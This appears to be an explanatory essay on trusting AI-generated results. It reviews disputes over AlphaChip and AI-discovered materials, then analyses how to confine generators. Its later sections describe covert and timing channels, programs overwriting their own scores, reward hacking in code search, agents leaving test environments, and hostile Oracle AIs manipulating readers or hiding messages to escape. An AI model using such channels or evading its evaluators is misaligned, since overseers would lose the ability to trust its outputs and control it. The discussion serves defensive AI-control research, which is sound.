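In 2023 the team reported that AlphaChip's wires were 7 to 10% shorter when Google's code received starting positions from commercial software, a step the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. This advantage disappeared with newer code and a 7-nanometre design. Goldie and colleagues had also found no loss of quality on a TPU block when they left out the starting positions.

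*Nature* investigated the paper and in September 2024 published an addendum with more detail on the method. Goldie and colleagues quote one of the journal's editors as concluding that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov replied that the addendum left the main concerns unanswered and that its new results covered only one more confidential block. The editors' decision is a reason to doubt that the paper contains serious errors, but it doesn't give outsiders the data needed to check the comparisons.

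Google released the pre-trained model without its training data, and Markov warned that the data might include circuits that people later use to test the model. Such an overlap would normally help AlphaChip, so it cannot explain why the model did worse than annealing.

The updated assessment has limits. Goldie and colleagues now recommend a newer program, DREAMPlace, for positioning the standard cells. The San Diego team left it out of the main comparison because they wanted to test the 2021 method, so their results do not show how well Google's best current version works. Their full routing tests at 7 nanometres also used an academic model of the technology. The public files for Google's version of Ariane lacked the information needed for routing, so the team could only estimate wire lengths.

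### AlphaChip in Google's own chips

Google's strongest evidence comes from tests and products that don't rely on the proxy. In May 2020, its engineers compared layouts for 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced each one. They ranked the layouts by measures of the finished chip, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4.

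This well-designed test supports the opposite conclusion from the San Diego results, but both sets of results could be correct. AlphaChip had been trained on TPU blocks, which may be more like the test blocks than like public processors, and the engineers may have used the commercial tools differently. Outsiders cannot check these explanations because the blocks are secret and the software licences prohibit published comparisons.

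Google has also used AlphaChip's layouts in real products. Goldie and colleagues list 10 layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in Trillium, the latest when they wrote, and 7 in a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that in all three TPU generations, AlphaChip's layouts needed less wire on average than layouts by Google's engineers. The chip company MediaTek has adapted the method for its own designs.

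Markov suggested that a company might use an inferior in-house tool on blocks that don't limit a chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call the idea absurd for a project worth billions of dollars, and say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts even after they beat human experts on the measurements. Their reply is persuasive, because repeated use by cautious engineers is good evidence that AlphaChip produces competitive layouts for Google's chips.

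The number of AlphaChip layouts in production is weak evidence that AlphaChip is better than annealing, because it doesn't show what annealing would have achieved on the same blocks. The unpublished Google study, whose authors had access to TPU blocks, favoured annealing, but an internal committee decided that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions. Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee scripts with which AlphaChip beat the study's annealing results.

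Google's production use of AlphaChip shows how a company can work with an unreliable proxy. AlphaChip's score does not decide what Google manufactures, because engineers still have to complete the design with commercial software, check that signals arrive on time, and compare the result with their own layout. If the proxy has favoured a poor arrangement, they can discard it, losing some computing time.

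## The dispute over AI-discovered materials

A chip company can measure a finished design and discard it if the proxy was wrong. Laboratory experiments should provide the same check on new materials, but in the best-known case, chemists disagreed about what the experiments had produced.

In November 2023, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced that Google DeepMind's GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. On the same day, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Critics replied that most of GNoME's crystals were neither very new nor useful, and that the A-Lab had made no new materials at all.

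### From a formula to a powder

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in every direction, so a candidate consists of a chemical formula and a position for each atom in the repeating unit. GNoME first estimates the candidate's energy with a neural network. Graphcore Research's *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* explains that the network treats atoms as points and links those close together. The network learned from earlier physics calculations and is much faster than them, but it can be wrong about unfamiliar crystals.

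The most promising candidates are therefore evaluated with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method for calculating how electrons behave in a material. The results also become training data for the network. DFT normally gives the energy of a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero.

Low energy alone does not make a compound stable, because its atoms might reach an even lower energy by forming other compounds. Suppose the pure elements A and B have an energy of 0, and the known compound AB has −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom. Someone predicts a compound A₃B with −0.15 eV per atom. Four atoms of A₃B could instead form two atoms of pure A and two atoms' worth of AB, with an average energy of

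(2 × 0 + 2 × (−0.40)) / 4 = −0.20 eV

A mixture of known compounds has a lower energy than A₃B, so A₃B should tend to break up. On a graph of energy against composition, the lowest energies that any mixture of known compounds can reach form a line called the convex hull, and A₃B lies 0.05 eV above it. If its energy were −0.25 eV, A₃B would lie below the existing hull and count as stable.

A₃B can lose its stable status when someone discovers a new competing compound. If A₂B turns out to have −0.36 eV per atom, A₃B is no longer stable, because it can split into A₂B and pure A, which average −0.27 eV per atom. GNoME's crystals competed with one another in this way. The 2.2 million structures were below the previously known hull, but Google DeepMind lists only 381,000 as stable on the updated hull.

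Knowing that a material is on the hull does not tell chemists how to make it. At the A-Lab, software trained on published papers proposed a recipe, and robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured the product by X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, so each crystal produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. If the analysis showed too little of the target material, the A-Lab changed the recipe and tried again.

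### Ordered predictions and disordered crystals

Many crystals are disordered, meaning that atoms of similar elements are scattered at random over the same sites. Table salt and potassium chloride, for example, can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium share sites this way. DFT requires a definite atom at each site, so a prediction normally gives each element fixed sites. If chemists already know the disordered version but the novelty check covers only ordered crystals, the prediction looks new.

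Heat favours disorder. The stable arrangement of atoms at a given temperature is the one with the lowest free energy. When two elements share a set of sites equally and at random, the disorder lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 for each atom on those sites, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 0.000086 eV per kelvin. At 1,000°C this is 0.076 eV. If ordering the atoms lowers the energy by less than that, the random arrangement is the stable one at that temperature, even though DFT correctly predicts that the ordered one has the lower energy at absolute zero.

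One of the A-Lab's targets, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how diffraction can distinguish the two. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel have separate positions and the pattern repeats every 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Layers a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ at an angle θ given by

λ = 2d sin θ

With a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, θ is about 10.6°, and the detector should record a peak at twice that, 21.1°. If the metals are mixed at random, the layers halfway between the reflecting ones are identical to them and cancel this peak. Leeman, Liu and colleagues point out in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the A-Lab's pattern had no such peak.

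The size of the repeating unit indicates the composition. It measures 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the magnesium oxide value to the nickel oxide value, so about a quarter of its metal atoms were nickel. The robots had combined the right ingredients in the intended proportions, but the product was a random mixture of a kind chemists had studied for years.

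### Rereading the A-Lab's patterns

Leeman and colleagues examined all 43 products in the A-Lab paper, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was a new material. The A-Lab had classed 36 samples as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of those samples.

| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 |
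|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted ordering | 24 |
| A model that fits the pattern very badly | 18 |
| An analysis based on a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| A compound that chemists had already reported | 3 |

Five of the products were lead antimony oxides that chemists had described in disordered form in the 1980s. In one of them, tin and antimony share sites. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered versions have nearly identical X-ray patterns. Even a perfect analysis of the A-Lab's data could not have shown which version it had made.

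Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material must also rule out known materials that could explain the same data. A test that checks only whether the target fits the data will pass any material with a similar pattern. The problem is worse when a laboratory keeps changing its recipe until a sample passes, because it will also stop at a false positive.

The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs for their own refinements, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. But for Mg₃NiO₄, the missing peak is strong evidence even without elaborate fitting.

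Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab project, defended the results but conceded that a human could produce a better refinement, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. In *Author Correction*, published about two years after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand. They removed one compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive from diffraction alone. This lowered the success rate from 71% (41 of 58 targets) to 63% (36 of 57).

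They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and "inorganic" has now replaced the word in the paper's title. Ceder told Nature that researchers typically count a disordered version of a predicted ordered compound as a success. That standard is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a compound without a published recipe. But the critics were right about novelty, because the standard is much too weak for a claim of discovery. A laboratory can meet it by making something that chemists have known for decades.

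### Objections to GNoME's list

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, argue that a prediction should be credible, novel and useful. They found little evidence that GNoME's crystals were all three. The list of 384,870 stable structures includes 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in tiny quantities. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, these two groups make up about 11% of the list.

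Disorder is also a problem in GNoME's list. In TbSmSeO₂, GNoME gives terbium and samarium separate positions although the two have the same charge and nearly the same size. Separating similar atoms makes a crystal less symmetrical, and the effect is visible across the list. The four most common types of symmetry in the list, which cover about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry, whereas only one of the 24 most common types among experimentally known crystals lacks one. Johannes Margraf and colleagues trained a model on experimental structures and used it to estimate that 80 to 84% of the listed compounds would be disordered in reality.

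Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a known structure, usually with different elements. But even if one entry in ten had a new structure, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time, so the list could still contain tens of thousands of new structures. DeepMind replied that putting different elements into known structures was part of the design, and the critics themselves say that entirely new structure types are rare. The reply is fair, but it does not address the objection about disorder.

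In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Robert Palgrave, one of the A-Lab's critics, gives H₂O₁₁ as an example of a prediction that most high-school students could recognise as wrong. DeepMind stood by all its claims and said that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. By October 2025, DeepMind counted more than 700.

Those 700 compounds show that many of GNoME's predictions are correct, but they do not establish a success rate, because they make up about 0.2% of the stable list and chemists probably favoured compounds they expected to be able to make. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author of the GNoME paper, accepts that many of the ordered structures will turn out to be disordered, and describes the tool as a signpost to compounds worth investigating. Cheetham and Seshadri think the approach is sound, so the remaining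 disagreement is mostly about DeepMind's claim to have expanded the number of known stable materials tenfold.

### MatterGen's showcase compound

Microsoft's MatterGen, another AI system, generates crystals with properties the user requests. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers asked for a material with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. They made one of its suggestions, TaCr₂O₆, and measured its bulk modulus at 169 gigapascals. Microsoft describes the material as novel.

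Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that MatterGen's compound belongs to a family of tantalum chromium oxides that chemists first reported in 1971. The reference data that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty included a close relative with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, in which the two metals share sites at random. The check did not match the two compounds because MatterGen's version has twice as much chromium as tantalum, fixed positions for the metals and a repeating unit three times as long.

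Juelsholt also found that the analysis of the real sample relied on a model with perfectly motionless atoms, which is physically impossible. The amount the atoms vibrate and the elements present both affect the heights of the peaks, so an error in one distorts the estimate of the other. After correcting this mistake, Juelsholt estimated that tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms, compared with 33% in the predicted compound and 50% in the known one.

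The known compound also has a bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals, closer to the researchers' target of 200. Juelsholt admits that the corrected composition could also be wrong, because details of the measuring instrument are missing, and suggests measuring the sample again. Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen proposed, but it belongs to a continuous series that chemists already knew, so calling it novel is hard to defend. Apart from some iron oxides that MatterGen's developers had already suspected of being disordered, Juelsholt could not find another published prediction with this problem. The case therefore does not show that MatterGen usually repeats known compounds.

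### Thirty-four predictions in a furnace

In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues reported a more systematic test in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They chose 34 three-element compounds that public databases list on or near the hull, melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, and examined the products by X-ray diffraction.

| Result | Number of targets |
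|---|---|
| An ordered compound with the target formula | 8 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another random mixture of the elements | 1 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Not identified | 4 |

Three of the eight ordered compounds were already known. The team had screened out known compounds mainly with the databases, and found the older papers only in a later, more thorough search. Three others, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were completely new.

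The hull itself was an unreliable guide. Of the 31 targets in more than one database, 14 are below the hull in one and above it in another. For two compounds, the databases' values differ by about 0.1 eV per atom, twice the gap that made A₃B unstable in the earlier example. Failing to make a compound by one method also doesn't show that it is impossible to make, since a different temperature or starting material might work.

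A candidate material can be stable, makeable, new or useful without being the other three. Diamond is useful and made in factories, but graphite is more stable at ordinary pressure. For the formula YCoSi, the furnace produced a known structure with an energy 0.032 eV per atom higher than that of the predicted one. An actinium compound might be stable and new, but hardly anyone could obtain enough of it to use. The three new compounds from the furnace still need a use, and for the two that are mostly platinum, it would have to be a valuable one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Crystal Structural Prototypes* (2026) recommends reporting stability and evidence of synthesis separately, which would at least keep readers from confusing the two.

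### Better tests for disorder and novelty

Di Gianluca and colleagues found that three quick checks would have removed most of the failures. A compound passed if one database placed it below the hull, a learned model gave it less than a 20% chance of being disordered, and its predicted structure would not collapse under small vibrations. Eleven targets passed, and eight of them formed ordered compounds, while none of the other 23 did. The combined filter would have raised the success rate from eight in 34 to eight in 11, but the evidence for it comes from the same 34 results, so it needs a test on new targets.

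A larger margin below the hull seems to help as well. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier search by Gautier's group in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed. The purest products were at least 0.13 eV per atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the eight that formed in the new study. Calculation errors are much less likely to reverse a stability prediction when the margin is that large. Gautier's group had also restricted its search to a family of compounds that chemists understand well, so the margin may not be the only reason for its success.

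In *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a novelty test that accounts for disorder. It starts with a predicted ordered crystal, works out which more symmetrical structures would result if some elements shared sites, and looks for those structures among experimentally known crystals. They applied it to 35 predicted compounds that the A-Lab had reported making. The test and a manual search by Leeman and colleagues together found known disordered versions of 22. The paper also reports that AI systems with built-in symmetry rules were two to four times less likely to generate ordered versions of known disordered crystals. A match does not prove that the ordered version is impossible to make, but it identifies a known disordered crystal that the laboratory may have made instead.

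The A-Lab's analysis has also changed. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) describes a run of 1,035 samples in which a program called Dara ranked possible combinations of compounds by how well each explained the diffraction pattern. The researchers excluded nine samples because the analysis was poor. Comparing several explanations answers part of the critics' complaint, but doesn't help when two fit equally well. Di Gianluca and colleagues had this problem with two compounds that contain iron and cobalt, neighbours in the periodic table. The peaks that would reveal whether the two metals are ordered are at most 0.04% as strong as the largest peak. Neutron diffraction could show whether they are ordered, because iron and cobalt scatter neutrons very differently.

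## Limiting the generator to what the evaluator lets through

The third premise of the argument for trusted checks is that the generator affects the world only through accepted candidates. The evaluator's verdict can't ensure this, because rejecting a program doesn't undo what it did while the evaluator was running it. Whether the premise holds depends on how well engineers isolate the generator and its candidates, and on what people do with the results.

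### Routes out of the system

A generator can have effects in at least five ways.

| Route | Example | Does the verdict control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running a candidate's code | A script relaunches itself until the computer crashes | No, because the code runs before there is a verdict |
| Changing the evaluator's memory or files | A program overwrites its own score | No, and the verdict becomes unreliable |
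| Using the network | A program sends data to another computer | No |
| Being read by people | An engineer copies an idea from a candidate | Only if people never see rejected candidates |
| Later use of accepted results | A scheduling rule runs in a data centre | Yes, for the properties in the specification |

People often see rejected candidates. AlphaEvolve keeps the full source code of every program it generates, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* explains how developers can search this record.

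### Confinement and covert channels

Lampson (1973) described this problem long before language models existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, such as a company that uses a tax program on its accounts. If the program miscalculates the tax, the wrong figures are evidence of the error, but the figures can still be correct if the program secretly sends the accounts to its author. Confinement means restricting a running program so that it cannot pass information to any program except the one that called it.

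Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program can leave data for its author to collect. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for using the program, are meant to carry some information, but the program can encode extra information in them. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. For example, a program could run heavy computations to signal a 1 and pause to signal a 0, and another program on the same machine could read the signal by measuring how much its own work slows down. Even a very faint signal can get through reliably if the sender repeats it enough.

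In a program search, the score is a legitimate channel, and the time a candidate takes to finish is a covert one. A candidate can encode up to 64 bits of information in a score stored as a 64-bit number, but rounding the score to one of 1,000 levels reduces this to about 10 bits.

The simplest defence is to forbid a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson considered this impractical because programs need the operating system for almost everything. The alternative is to allow calls only to programs that are trusted or confined themselves, and to let the caller decide what goes into the remaining channels. For instance, the caller could slow down fast runs so that every run takes the same time. According to slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner thought in a 1975 reply that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert channels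 would make systems unreasonably slow. Lampson's less demanding option was to accept some leakage and limit the amount.

Covert channels are probably a minor concern for today's program searches, because they only work if a receiver can decode the signal. A program can delete a file without one, so it makes sense to secure files, memory and the network first.

Lampson also required that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. Evolutionary search breaks this rule by design, storing programs and showing them to the model again. AlphaEvolve's evaluator can also send the model short notes, including error messages. A program can influence the wording of its own error messages, so its text may reach the prompt for the next program. Google advises users to shorten these messages, though its reason is that their contents can trigger safety filters and stall the search.

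### Running a program and checking a proof

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* explains that AlphaEvolve calls the evaluation function for every candidate. A user can set a limit of up to 100,000 programs. Even if the user keeps only the best one, the computer may have run the 99,999 others.

Alexander Novikov, who worked on both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, told Dharna and colleagues that searches for code seem particularly prone to reward hacking. A program can interfere with the environment in which the evaluator runs it, whereas a list of numbers can do so only if the software that reads it has a bug.

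A finished proof is more like the list of numbers, because Lean's kernel checks it without running any program written by the prover. But a Lean file also contains tactics, programs that produce the proof, and the file's author can write new ones. Building the file runs them, and The Lean Language Reference warns that they can perform arbitrary actions. Buzzard put Claude's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before trying to compile them. He explains on Xena that AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

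The bug fixed in Lean 4.32.1 shows why this separation matters. Only a program running in the kernel's own process, and so sharing its memory, could exploit the bug. The Lean Language Reference notes that such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug gave attackers no new opportunity. It did not affect people who checked proofs with comparator.

Comparator builds the submitted file in a sandbox and passes only the exported proof to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference lists five definite soundness bugs among the fixes in Lean 4.33.0, three of which did not affect comparator's users. The other two, including the Collatz bug, could still be exploited after the export because the exploit was in the proof itself. Isolation protects the kernel from the prover's programs, but the kernel must still check the proof correctly.

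Reservoir's *Comparator* page tells users not to compile the submitted file before running Comparator, because that build could alter the trusted file containing the theorem statement. The sandbox lets a build read every file on the computer but write to only a few places. This protects the verdict better than it protects private data, so it is sensible to check untrusted proofs on a machine that holds no such data.

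To speed up long calculations in a Lean proof, an author can have a compiled program do them and the kernel accept the results without checking them. The Lean Language Reference explains that comparator could not check such proofs because it had no access to Lean's compiler. Anyone who wanted comparator's level of checking had to do without the faster method.

### Isolation in discovery systems

A search for faster code has to run its candidates, but engineers can limit what the candidates can reach. Google Cloud tells AlphaEvolve's users to inspect each program's source code before compiling it, and to reject and severely penalize any program that contains certain operations, such as `eval` and `exec`, which can run text as new code. Programs that pass run in an isolated environment for at most 30 minutes. A program that exceeds the limit also gets a severe penalty, such as a score of −100,000.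 Ellenberg and colleagues added a similar inspection to their version of FunSearch.

Source inspection catches only the operations on its list, and it can reject harmless programs that use them for ordinary purposes. It can't replace a time limit, because no inspection can determine for every program whether it will finish, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. Google Cloud also recommends checking the outside software a program relies on and deciding whether company policy allows the program to run.

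In Google's service, the language model runs on Google's servers and the customer's software runs and scores the candidates, so the scoring code never has to appear in a prompt. By default, the prompt includes only the part of the program that the model may edit. Google does this to save space and recommends including the whole program for complicated problems. Hiding the scoring code makes its weaknesses harder to find, but a search can still find them by trial and error, because the scores show which changes worked.

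Keeping the scoring code in a separate process is a stronger protection than hiding it. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, which marks students' proofs, checks each submission again with comparator because the process that first reads it is untrusted. A Lean benchmark on Reservoir instead has solvers write only in the submission files and keeps the theorem statement and settings in files they are not supposed to edit.

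The same approach suits any search whose result is data. For a cap set, the evaluator could run the candidate program in a sandbox, save the 512 points it produces, and have a separate program check them. As long as the candidate could not reach the second program, nothing it did while running could make an invalid set pass. Speed is harder to separate from execution because the evaluator has to run the program to time it, but the clock should at least be outside the candidate's process.

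OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left test environments, so a sandbox belongs in the trusted base whenever a verdict depends on it. Comparator's documentation lists its sandbox as part of that base, along with the operating system and hardware.

### How many bits the generator chooses

Isolation can leave the accepted result as the generator's only route of influence. That influence then depends partly on how many different results the generator could have supplied. A choice among n possibilities carries log₂ n bits of information. A yes-or-no answer to a fixed question carries one bit, a choice from a list of 32 carries five, and a 10,000-byte program carries up to 80,000.

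The verifier reduces this number, but often not by much. If it accepts one file in a million, it removes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Even if it accepts only one file in 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰, the generator can still choose among 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ acceptable programs.

A strict specification can remove the choice altogether, as it does for the factors of 8,633 if the smaller one must come first.

A program can list the same 512 points of a cap set in any order, and the choice of order can carry about 3,875 bits, enough for several sentences of text. Sorting the points before anyone sees them removes those bits without changing the set. This follows Lampson's advice to let the caller decide what goes into a channel. A system can similarly strip the comments from a program and put the code in a standard layout, but the generator still chooses the algorithm.

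The timing of an answer can also carry information. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a LessWrong post, Paul Christiano imagines a hostile AI that can communicate only through a filter. The filter accepts a solution during the first ten minutes and always reports success or failure after exactly ten minutes. If the filter reported success immediately, the AI could choose in which of the 600 seconds to submit its solution, adding about nine bits to an answer that should carry only one.

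Bits measure how much the generator can choose, not how much harm it can do. A file of 80,000 random bits is harmless, while a wrong "yes" about a drug's safety could kill people. Short answers help because people can consider the consequences of every possible reply before they ask. They can do this for two replies and perhaps for 32, but not for 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs.

### Learning a result, reading it and using it

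The length of a proof hardly matters to people who only want to know whether the theorem is true. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) mentions a computer-generated proof about Pythagorean triples, whole numbers with a² + b² = c², that takes up 200 terabytes. A checker can reduce those 1.6 million billion bits to a single bit that shows whether the proof is valid. People also choose the theorem, so the generator affects only whether they get a valid proof.

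Someone who reads the proof can learn much more, and the generator has more influence over what they learn. Lean's kernel ignores comments, so a valid proof can come with a false explanation of why it works. Christiano gives a more extreme example, a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis that also contains an encoded threat. Misleading comments are much more likely with current systems, and a careful reader can catch them by comparing the explanation with the formal steps.

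The value often comes from reading what the generator produces. *AI and humanity's long conversation* describes an AlphaEvolve search that overnight found a program performing much better than anything the mathematicians had found before. They did not understand why it worked, so they had to "decompile" it into something with human meaning. The score showed that the program performed well, but the mathematicians had to judge the idea behind it themselves.

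Deploying a program gives the generator the most direct influence, because the program keeps acting after the check. It will receive inputs nobody tested, and it may have harmful properties that the specification does not cover. Engineers can still confine the program after accepting it. For example, the code for Google's scheduling rule may contain thousands of bits chosen by AlphaEvolve, but its only output is an ordering of suitable machines.

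### Systems that only answer questions

The most restricted kind of generator is an Oracle AI, which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom define in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even this kind of system is difficult to control. It can still influence events through people who act on its answers.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for a worst case in which an arbitrarily intelligent AI would get its highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it.

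A low-bandwidth Oracle is an AI that can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. The list might be "yes" and "no", or the names of 32 research projects competing for funding. A funder could pay for the recommended project and a randomly chosen one, then base the AI's reward on how the results compare. The judgement of which project did better can be entirely subjective. This lets people benefit from the AI's knowledge without reading anything it has written.

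Short answers can become unsafe in combination. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask two Oracles for five bits each, but approving the 32 messages that each Oracle can send does not approve all 1,024 pairs. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend splitting a question this way only if people can verify and reward the first part before asking for the second. They also require each Oracle to maximize only the reward for its next answer, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many safe ones.

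The counterfactual Oracle can give answers of any length, but only answers that nobody reads can earn it a reward. Usually, the Oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards accuracy. The Oracle therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers.

When the question has a numerical answer, the reward can be −(F − o)², where F is the true value and o is the Oracle's answer. Suppose a share price is equally likely to end up at 100 or 200. Answering 150 always gives a reward of −2,500, while answering 100 gives −5,000 on average, so the Oracle does best by giving the expected value, 150.

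Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, the company made 7.8. The network learned to predict profits perfectly when nobody saw the prediction, but its published predictions were wrong. The design is therefore better suited to predicting earthquakes, which do not respond to forecasts, than share prices.

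The experiment shows how the reward works, but it doesn't test whether a capable AI would refrain from manipulation. That depends on the AI caring only about the reward and being unable to manipulate the automatic scorer. Someone must also be able to find out the true answer. For example, to ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be prepared to test it whenever the answer goes unread.

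### What narrow answers cost

Christiano proposed recovering a whole proof by asking many yes-or-no questions. People first ask whether the AI can supply a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until it succeeds. They then ask whether it can supply a proof of that length that begins with 0, and continue one digit at a time. A checker confirms every "yes". If the AI always supplies a proof when it can, people end up with the first proof in a fixed order, and the AI cannot choose which one that is.

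The weakness is that nobody can confirm a "no". Suppose the shortest proofs are 0110 and 1011. If the AI fails to supply the one that begins with 0, people will end up with 1011, and the AI will have chosen the proof after all. Christiano proposed using a fresh AI for each question and destroying any that failed to supply a proof. Commenters replied that the AIs might still cooperate, and Christiano later added a note saying that the scheme does not work.

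Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* argues that a one-bit design is safe but too limited to be worth much. One speaker in its imagined dialogue accepts that learning only whether a proof is valid could advance some fields of mathematics by decades. But the speaker expects it to advance research on safe AI by only a week or a month, because most of that research consists of thinking up theorems.

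Arbital's standard is very high because it concerns how a restricted AI could protect the world from more dangerous ones. For more ordinary purposes, one bit can be very useful. A chip designer may only need to know whether a simplified circuit still does the same job as the original, and a mathematician may badly want to know whether a conjecture is true.

The objection is stronger when people want new ideas. If the researchers using FunSearch had learned only that it had found a larger cap set, they would not have seen the symmetry in the code it generated, which led them to a better result.

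## Filtering outputs compared with training on the verdict

Even a well-isolated generator can get better at producing candidates that its evaluator wrongly accepts. The fourth premise of the argument for trusted checks is that selecting on the verdict does not steer the generator towards such candidates. Whether this premise holds depends largely on what the system does with each verdict.

### Three ways to use a verdict

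| Arrangement | What the verdict changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering a frozen model | Which output people receive | Resampling until a program passes its tests |
| Prompt feedback | What the model reads before its next attempt | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's weights | AlphaProof, most reasoning models |

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train them partly on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question and the verifier gives each a reward, often just 1 or 0. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the group's average.

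### What filtering guarantees

Suppose a frozen model produces a harmful output with probability p, and a system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The output it keeps can be harmful only if at least one of the n is, and the chance of that is at most np. Choosing the best of n therefore makes any kind of output at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw, even if the evaluator always prefers that kind.

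A similar limit applies to a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something. Let a be the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts. Harmful outputs that pass make up at most p of all outputs, so their share of the accepted ones is at most

p / a

If p is one in a billion and a is one in a million, the accepted output has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful. If the task is so hard that only one output in a billion passes, the limit rises to 1, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee therefore weakens as tasks get harder, and hard tasks are the ones for which people most need a long search.

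The risk is often lower than the limit, which is calculated as if every harmful output passes the verifier. If the verifier rejects 99% of harmful outputs, the chance in the first example falls to one in 100,000. But the limit covers only one use of the filter. Someone who relies on it for 1,000 separate tasks, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk, has about a 63% chance of accepting something harmful at least once.

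It is also hard to show that p is small. If a million test outputs contain nothing harmful, p could still be about three in a million, at 95% confidence. For a filter that accepts one output in a million, the limit would then be 3, which is useless. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take about three billion clean test outputs, and someone who could recognise a harmful one.

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed designing AI systems around a limit of this kind. An ordinary maximiser takes whichever action has the highest expected score, however strange. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top-scoring share q. With q = 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original distribution. Sampling until acceptance works in much the same way, with the acceptance rate a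 in place of q, but a depends on the difficulty of the task, whereas a quantilizer's designer chooses q.

Researchers often measure selection by its divergence from the original model instead. This is the average, over the outputs that the system selects, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection made them. To calculate it for the best of n, let u be the share of possible outputs that score below a given one. Selection multiplies the probability of that output by nuⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n samples could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm gives

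ln n − (n − 1)/n

If some outputs tie, the divergence is lower, so this is an upper bound. The bound is 5.9 for a thousand samples and 12.8 for a million, so the divergence grows slowly. But the divergence is an average, so a rare disaster can become a thousand times more likely and barely change it. For rare events, it is more informative that no output can become more than n times as likely.

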